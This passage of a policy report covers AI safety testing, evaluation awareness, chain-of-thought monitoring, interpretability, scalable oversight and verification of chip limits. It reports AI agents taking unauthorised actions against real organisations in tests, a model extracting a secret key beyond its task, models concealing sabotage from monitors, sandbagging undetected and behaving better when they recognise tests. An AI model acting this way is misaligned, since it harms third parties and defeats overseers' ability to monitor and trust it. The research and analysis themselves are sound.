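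### Why a failure proves more than a clean record

Testing can show that a model sometimes does something, but no number of clean runs can prove that it never does. In 2026 UK AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. If 10 in 122 runs is the underlying rate, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have had almost a one-in-five chance of seeing no unauthorised action.

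After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test around the kind of problem that had led to it, giving models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and planting an easier, forbidden target nearby. The older GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

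A broader test did find failures. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records and had Astra carry out the next step of each in a simulation. An AI monitor flagged 34 (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for Sol, an older model. In one case, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra's rate is low, but at that rate a million such tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags.

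Failures in simulated tests can also be hard to interpret. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that no real system was at risk, the 60 runs are weaker evidence about how it would behave on real networks. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results, but it pointed out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

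### Models that recognise tests

When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is harder to interpret than its bad behavior, because the suspicion may be why it behaves well. Researchers measure evaluation awareness mainly by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by showing it transcripts and asking which ones come from tests.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. They also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly against their instructions when they were aware of a test. A year later Apollo found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.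 Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

A short calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the remaining tests, and in real use, it misbehaves with probability p. Each test then catches it with probability (1 − r)p, so after n clean tests the 95% limit becomes

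p ≈ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

The table gives the limit after 1,000 clean tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest rate of real misbehaviour still compatible with the tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | No limit |

The 3/n rule works only if the tests resemble real use. If the model can tell tests from real use and acts differently in each, the rule does not hold, and running more of the same tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests.

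Nobody knows the value of r. Counting the remarks in which a model says it is being tested can underestimate r, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. All the models in UK AISI's April study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked directly, but this does not prove that they make the distinction unasked.

More realistic tests solve part of the problem. In November 2025 UK AISI reported that it had made the simulated software around its tests realistic enough that models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks run there from real use. Models could still recognise alignment tests by their content, because ordinary work offers few obvious opportunities to sabotage safety research. Agents can also look for clues. In another experiment, an agent inside the institute's isolated test system identified the institute by name and inferred the identity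 of a staff member, despite countermeasures.

OpenAI's reuse of real coding tasks is a promising alternative. OpenAI asked an AI judge to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning contained references to being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests, while Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning contained such a reference, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor on this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes situations, which ordinary coding records seldom contain.

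### Reading a model's written reasoning

The steps that a reasoning model writes out are called its chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. The text can reveal things that the model's actions do not, such as whether a poor result on a safety test was an honest mistake or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

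OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that this method has become less reliable. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol, sometimes almost none, and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. It can also do harder tasks without writing any reasoning, in which case a monitor can check only Astra's actions.

Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models problems to solve and instructions for writing their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase. In texts of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI once asked a trivia question and told the models to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the correct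 answer. Harmless-looking reasoning therefore does not prove that a model is doing nothing harmful.

To test whether Astra could use this control to avoid detection, OpenAI told it to commit sabotage during a real coding task and hide the sabotage. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that were given only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor built for the test, which also had access to its actions, caught almost all the sabotage. But the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

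OpenAI released Astra anyway. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and Astra had broken fewer restrictions than Sol in OpenAI's tests. However, interpreting those tests depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which researchers use to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. If models write down less of their reasoning, a fall in remarks about tests could mean that they recognise fewer tests, or only that they no longer mention them. OpenAI promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit, which it did not publish, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

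Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Some outside researchers worry more about OpenAI's competitors, who they fear will copy and extend the technique until people cannot read any of a model's reasoning, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Even so, a company that rejects a more efficient design to keep reasoning readable could lose ground to rivals that adopt it, which is an argument for a common rule.

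### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. It could in principle detect a model that behaves well and writes innocent-looking reasoning while pursuing a hidden aim, because that aim might still affect its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. One common tool is a probe. Researchers record a model's activations while it does things they can label, such as lying and telling the truth, and train a simple classifier to separate the two. The classifier then scores how closely new activations resemble the examples of lying.

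In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of a contest between two teams that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The first team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag in certain conditions. The second team could not reliably identify which ones. Probes were more promising than studying the models' answers, but other behaviour that the first team had trained into the models could make the probe results misleading. Training a sandbagging model on one correct solution brought out its hidden ability, but the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

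An Anthropic experiment from March 2025 was more encouraging. Researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, did not. The experiment supports giving evaluators deep access, but the researchers had planted a fault for the teams to find. An auditor of a new frontier model does not know whether it has a hidden objective. Nobody has confirmed examples of such objectives arising on their own in frontier models, so there are none to train a probe on. A low score from a probe may therefore mean that the model is honest, or that its dishonesty looks different internally from the examples used to train the probe.

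Researchers can also use interpretability to improve tests of behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic weakened internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising that it was being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The increase shows roughly how much better the model behaves when it recognises a test, provided the researchers found the right patterns.

### From test results to a "very low" risk rating

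Developers have to make a decision based on this mixed evidence, and they explain it in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and risks. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model poses "very low alignment risk", though more than earlier Sonnet models did.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reveals how such a rating comes about. It resembles a short safety case with claims that build on each other:

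1. Dangerous hidden goals are unlikely from the start, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model.
2. Tests before release found no dangerous, coherent goals of this kind, and only limited misalignment that depended on context.
3. The model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks.

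The third claim makes the rating depend on the model's weaknesses. This was reasonable for a model that often failed at long tasks, but becomes harder to defend as models improve, even if they behave the same in tests.

Anthropic also rates new models by comparing them with older ones. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as "very low" risk, and that Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties. This comparison saves work, but a less capable model can still be more inclined to misbehave. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about alignment, which rests on tests with the weaknesses described above.

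*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of another "very low" rating. It argues that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence in some places, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. It questions whether the tests measure what they are meant to, and objects that the AI judges closely resemble the model they assess. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, adds that two measures of evaluation awareness disagreed. Opus 4.8 mentioned tests in its reasoning more often than recent models did, but a second measurement suggested it was less aware of being tested. Anthropic seemed confident that the second measurement was wrong.

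Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.8 as "very low" while acknowledging that it was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Because the label has no number attached, outsiders cannot tell how far the risk could rise before the label changed. Mowshowitz also warns that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is small.

### The case for combining imperfect methods

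Developers admit many of these limits and still consider the combined evidence good enough to release present models. A model with a dangerous hidden plan would have to behave well in tests, keep the plan out of its written reasoning and avoid suspicious actions in ordinary work. Present models seem too unreliable to do this for long. OpenAI has not observed Astra reaching its monitors' top severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The company attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and an overly generous reading of instructions.

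Researchers who work on AI control, including a group at Redwood Research, rely on staged attacks like those in the previous section rather than trusting a model's intentions to be good. OpenAI's hidden sabotage test was one such attack. Its result is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness because the model is told to misbehave and doesn't have to infer what the testers want. Staged attacks are still vulnerable to sandbagging, because a model that held back during them would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it did so undetected, even by monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

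Researchers have used several different methods to look for a coherent, long-term plan by current models against their developers and have found none, which makes such a plan unlikely. The evidence cannot show that these models stay within their instructions, because agents have already attacked real organisations during tests run by experts.

Each new model also needs fresh evidence. Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, but it was harder to test and monitor. A single new model would be unlikely to weaken several methods at once if they were independent, but they all depend on the model being unable to see through them, which becomes less certain as models grow more capable.

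## Whether safety can be established before superintelligence exists

Everything developers know about AI safety comes from systems that people can still switch off. A superintelligence would be far more capable than these systems, and someone would have to judge whether it was safe before it existed. A mistake might be impossible to correct.

Engineers often extrapolate beyond what they have tested. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in the wind four months after it opened, because its designers had applied familiar methods to an unusually light and narrow deck. Engineers studied the collapse and began testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels. If a superintelligence failed, there might be nobody left to study the failure. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* contrasts failures that people can learn from with one that "kills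 the observer". The commenter argues that gradual progress doesn't remove this difference, because methods developed before the dangerous point still have to work beyond it.

### The argument that present methods would fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty described earlier. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues roughly as follows:

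1. Developers train AI systems without choosing their goals directly. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
2. A superintelligence would have options that no system had in training, so it would almost certainly end up pursuing something that people do not want.
3. It would have reason to take the resources people need to live, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. It would also be able to take them.
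4. Nobody could correct the error afterwards.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

The conclusion covers only systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*. A much better understanding of how training shapes goals could undermine the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares support that premise by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

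Few researchers dispute the first premise, and reward hacking is an everyday example. The second is much less certain. A system's goals could differ from the intended ones in ways that do little harm, and one analogy cannot establish that such cases are very rare. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI systems might take over but rejects the claim that this is more than 98% likely. A review in Lawfare finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

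The title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) raises a different objection, that the theory cannot be proved wrong. The objection has some force, because if a system too weak to overpower humans would behave well whatever its goals, good behaviour by today's models cannot count against the theory. That does not make the theory false. A government could also reject the 98% figure and still consider a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable.

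### The argument for progress by steps

Optimists reply that nobody has to leap from today's models to a superintelligence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a plan of this kind in order to criticise it. The plan depends on four premises:

1. Researchers can establish that a current AI agent is not scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
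2. The next generation of agents will be only slightly more capable.
3. People and current agents together can find out how to align the next generation and check the result.
4. The new agents can then help to align and check their own successors.

If all four hold at every step, the process could lead to an aligned superintelligence without anyone having to judge a system far more capable than they are. If a method failed while the agents were still weak enough to contain, researchers could also correct it.

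Yudkowsky had already given one answer in *AGI Ruin*: "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". An agent's behaviour may change suddenly even if its ability grows smoothly, because an agent with hidden goals has little reason to act on them while people can stop it and a good reason once they cannot. Supporters of the stepwise plan can respond that some agents would probably misjudge the moment and reveal themselves, and that a checker only slightly weaker than the agent might notice its preparations. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which researchers have begun to test.

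### How well weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Scalable oversight is the use of weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured it with four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They rated the models' general ability by Elo score, a system borrowed from chess. A player rated d points below its opponent wins with probability

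p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using scores from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted separate scores for each role in each game and calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
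|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. These estimates already assume the best possible number of intermediate steps. At each step, an overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next overseer. Extra steps helped most in games where greater general ability improved the overseer more than its opponent. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more. Smarter models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them better.

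The games are crude because Engels and colleagues told models to deceive and had one model decide the outcome of the wargames by telling a story. Real overseers could also use methods the games left out, such as reading a model's activations or restricting its access. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but they undermine any assumption that a chain of overseers will work by default.

Oversight would also have to succeed again with every new generation. If each generation escapes control with probability p, and a new one arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

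t = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If a new generation of models arrives every six months and each carries a 10% risk, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 3.3 years. With a 1% risk per generation, it takes about 34 years. This calculation assumes that the risk per generation stays constant, but it might rise as the models improve or fall as researchers learn.

### AI systems that do safety research

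AI agents can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of them at Anthropic, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to requests designed to get around safeguards. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the results on several public tests and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

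The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so agents could try many more ideas on the same budget.

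In a second experiment, a weaker model worked on a slightly stronger one, as the stepwise plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had tuned the data against that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how safe the model is. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

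Chen and colleagues note that the tests are a proxy for behaviour in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and confirmed suspected cheating, so the researchers and their checker probably shared any blind spot it has.

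The faults in the study were also the easy part of the problem, because people had already described them and built tests for them. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the hardest alignment work consists of judgements nobody can grade, such as how far an experiment on a weak model applies to a strong one. Even if agents aren't scheming, rewarding them for work that looks right will leave the errors people are worst at spotting, and the agents may also make mistakes a human would not, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it.

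Combining many studies is dangerous if they share a weakness. Suppose experts think a model is equally likely to be scheming or not. An honest model passes every study, and a scheming one passes each study half the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about one in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes them all. The chance that the model is scheming is then about one in 11. These figures are invented, but a shared false assumption could make a real safety assessment wrong by a similar factor, even if the studies had no other errors.

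### What extra time would buy

Both sides of this argument could use more time, and Amodei wants a slowdown partly to provide it. The benefit depends on how quickly research lowers the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a simple model. The philosopher assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by an aligned superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it at time t would kill everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but people continue to die of other causes. If m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

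t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

A negative result means launching at once. The table applies the formula to several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A pause is worth little in this model if research hardly advances during it, so anyone who wants a pause should also want to fund research. But the model allows very large risks because it counts only the interests of people now alive. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best launch date still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom acknowledges in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out an analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk. Including future generations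 would justify a much longer wait. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the real system. But at that point someone could also steal the system, or it might escape from its testers. For this reason, the draft treaty would stop development much earlier. A late pause also requires developers to recognise the right moment, and OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

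Much safety research doesn't need frontier models. Chen and colleagues developed their methods using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and researchers can work on theories of how training generalises without any model. Other questions require strong systems, because weak ones cannot hide their reasoning or work for days before a fault appears. During a halt, chips that would otherwise train new models could run automated researchers on today's frontier models.

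The idle computing power is also a danger, because developers could use it all at once when the halt ends. Suppose a halt lasts three years, and each year training efficiency triples and the largest computing cluster doubles in size. A developer could then immediately start a run with 27 × 8 = 216 times the effective compute of the one it had cancelled. At the growth rates mentioned earlier, four- to fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for efficiency, this is about two years of normal progress, so the halt would have delayed the frontier by only about one year. Developers would also skip the intermediate models that the stepwise argument depends on.

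States could reduce this jump by limiting chip production, as the draft treaty allows, or by gradually raising the ceiling on training. Bostrom lists this jump among the ways a pause could backfire. A pause could also come so early that people refuse another one later, or include exemptions that move development into the military. But he thinks it might be useful for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a limited time if both were about to build dangerous systems at the same time.

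### Research that rivals could share

Scientists from rival countries already agree on many research priorities. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and drew up *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. Its priorities on loss of control include tests that still work when a model recognises them, clear red lines, and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It argues that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the research often puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage.

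Some safety research is risky for rival states to do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a partner plant a flaw in shared software. For example, training models on human ratings made them safer but also much more useful, and testing whether a model can help to build a biological weapon may require information that governments keep secret. The researchers consider cooperation particularly suitable for shared protocols and for verification methods, which the next section covers.

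The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Scientific ties between the United States and China are also stronger than their political relations suggest. Researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those of any other pair, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Most American papers on AI safety still have no foreign co-author, and counts of published papers leave out research that companies don't publish.

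One low-risk project would be a contest in finding hidden faults. A Chinese team could train a fault into an openly available model and challenge an American team to find it, and then the two could swap roles. Neither side would have to reveal its best model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so the results would be reasonably up to date. The teams would need to agree on which faults were safe to plant and which detection methods to publish, since a developer could use a published method to train a model to evade it.

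### Milestones that an agreement could adopt

Research milestones could replace the scientific consensus that the October 2025 statement requires. The candidate milestones below draw on the studies by Engels, Chen and Bowkis and their colleagues, and on the priorities agreed in Singapore.

| Milestone | Possible test | Testable before superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors find hidden faults | A rival team plants faults in models or in a body of research | Yes, for planted faults |
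| Non-experts with AI help judge difficult work correctly | Experts who know the answers mark their judgements | Yes, up to the level of the experts |
| Researchers predict the next model's faults | They register predictions before training and compare them with the results | Yes, with each new model |
| Weaker systems reliably oversee stronger ones | Staged contests across a fixed gap in ability | Yes, between existing systems |
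| Alignment survives further training and long tasks | Retrain aligned models, then observe them for days or weeks | Yes, but it needs strong models and much computing power |
| Models cannot distinguish tests from real use | Ask models and independent judges to tell them apart | Partly; a model may hide what it knows |
| Experts can reliably estimate the risk from a superintelligence | Compare their estimates with what happens | No |

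Negotiators would have to set pass marks. By the 3/n rule, auditors would have to find about 300 planted faults of one kind in a row to show that they miss fewer than 1%. They would also have to examine sound models, since otherwise a team could pass by reporting a fault in every model. Independent institutes would need to keep the faults secret and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise train their auditing tools on the answers.

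The third milestone, prediction, might do most to narrow the disagreement between supporters of the stepwise plan and Yudkowsky and Soares. Both sides could register forecasts for each new model, including forecasts of how its behaviour would change when it gained new powers. A long record of accurate forecasts would support the stepwise plan, though only for systems weaker than a superintelligence. Repeated surprises would be a strong reason to stop. Under a complete halt, researchers could no longer make such forecasts about stronger models, but they could still forecast how existing models would respond to retraining.

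An agreement could therefore treat the six wholly or partly testable milestones as necessary but not sufficient. If developers missed any of them, the ceiling on training would stay where it was. If they met all six, the treaty body could raise the ceiling slightly and require developers to repeat the tests on the stronger models. The seventh would remain a matter of judgement, so governments would have to decide how far to raise the ceiling without a test for it.

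## How states could verify each other's compliance

A limit on training is useful only if each country can tell that the others are keeping to it. Verification is the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another keeps it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, break the job down into four questions:

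1. Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the chips in known data centres do anything else?
4. Does anyone have chips or data centres that they did not declare?

A state that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to detect it. Perfect monitoring of known data centres would therefore achieve little if a rival could run a secret one.

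### Finding the chips

AI chips are easier for inspectors to track than electricity use or algorithms. Few companies can make the chips, while electricity has countless other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the bottlenecks in chip production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

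Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which it checks against permits and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips.

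*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests two ways to close this gap. In the simpler one, states declare their chips, and inspectors visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. In the other, the chips report their own locations.

The second method relies on timing, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond of the signal being sent, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Developers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)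 cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles' accuracy at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that smugglers could route the signals through other computers. However, a detour delays the reply, so it can only make a chip look further away. A better attack would be to extract the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity and put it in a cheap device near the server. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. Inspectors would also have to decide what to do about chips that stopped replying, since some would be broken and others stolen.

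### The American law on chip location

The United States is close to requiring such checks for exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check for exported advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the check could consist of inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that CSET found signals the cheapest option and that they are the hardest to evade.

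The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the bill's supporters won the last lawmaker's approval they needed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the whole package.

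On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software lets American officials check where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. If the total is only slightly above 100,000, the software covers about 0.5% of the chips in Epoch's count. Nvidia has not announced a start date or any penalties.

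These measures enforce American export controls, and a treaty would need measures that China also trusted. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. If Washington alone can read a tracking signal, Beijing has a reason to buy Chinese chips without one. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a chip but not disable it. However, Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to confirm its licence before connecting, which would increase China's suspicion. For a treaty, both governments would need to examine the tracking system, and Chinese chips would need one too.

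### How long a forbidden training run takes

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate how quickly it could break the rules. If n chips each perform s operations per second and spend a share u of their maximum speed on useful work, a training run of C operations takes

t = C / (n × s × u)

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 16 of them running at 40% utilisation perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, and about five years to reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

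Lower-precision arithmetic shortens these times. A chip can work with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but take up half the space, and the H100 processes them about twice as fast. The same 16 chips would then need nine days and two and a half years. (At 50% utilisation, they would need the week and two years mentioned earlier for the draft treaty.) DeepSeek has already trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which are even faster to process. A treaty that limited the number of chips would therefore have to base the limit on the fastest arithmetic that is good enough for training, or restrict which formats the chips could use.

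The same formula shows how accurate inspectors would have to be. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 31 times the draft's ceiling. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the chips' work, the other 5% could still hide a forbidden run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, these chips could not break the limit in 90 days even without inspections. A low ceiling gives more protection against efficient training methods, but it is much harder to verify.

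### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. They developed these layers for AI work that uses thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom inspectors must trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The software, models and data a chip uses | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Early versions exist, but a state could probably hack them |
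| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The makers of the taps, after both sides have examined them | Needs technical development |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The makers of the sensors and of the computers that analyse the readings | Early experiments |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees have seen | Employees willing to report violations | Could start soon |
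| Interviews | Employees' answers and any contradictions | The interviewers' ability to notice lies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants' reports and other secret sources | Each state's own agencies | Already in use |

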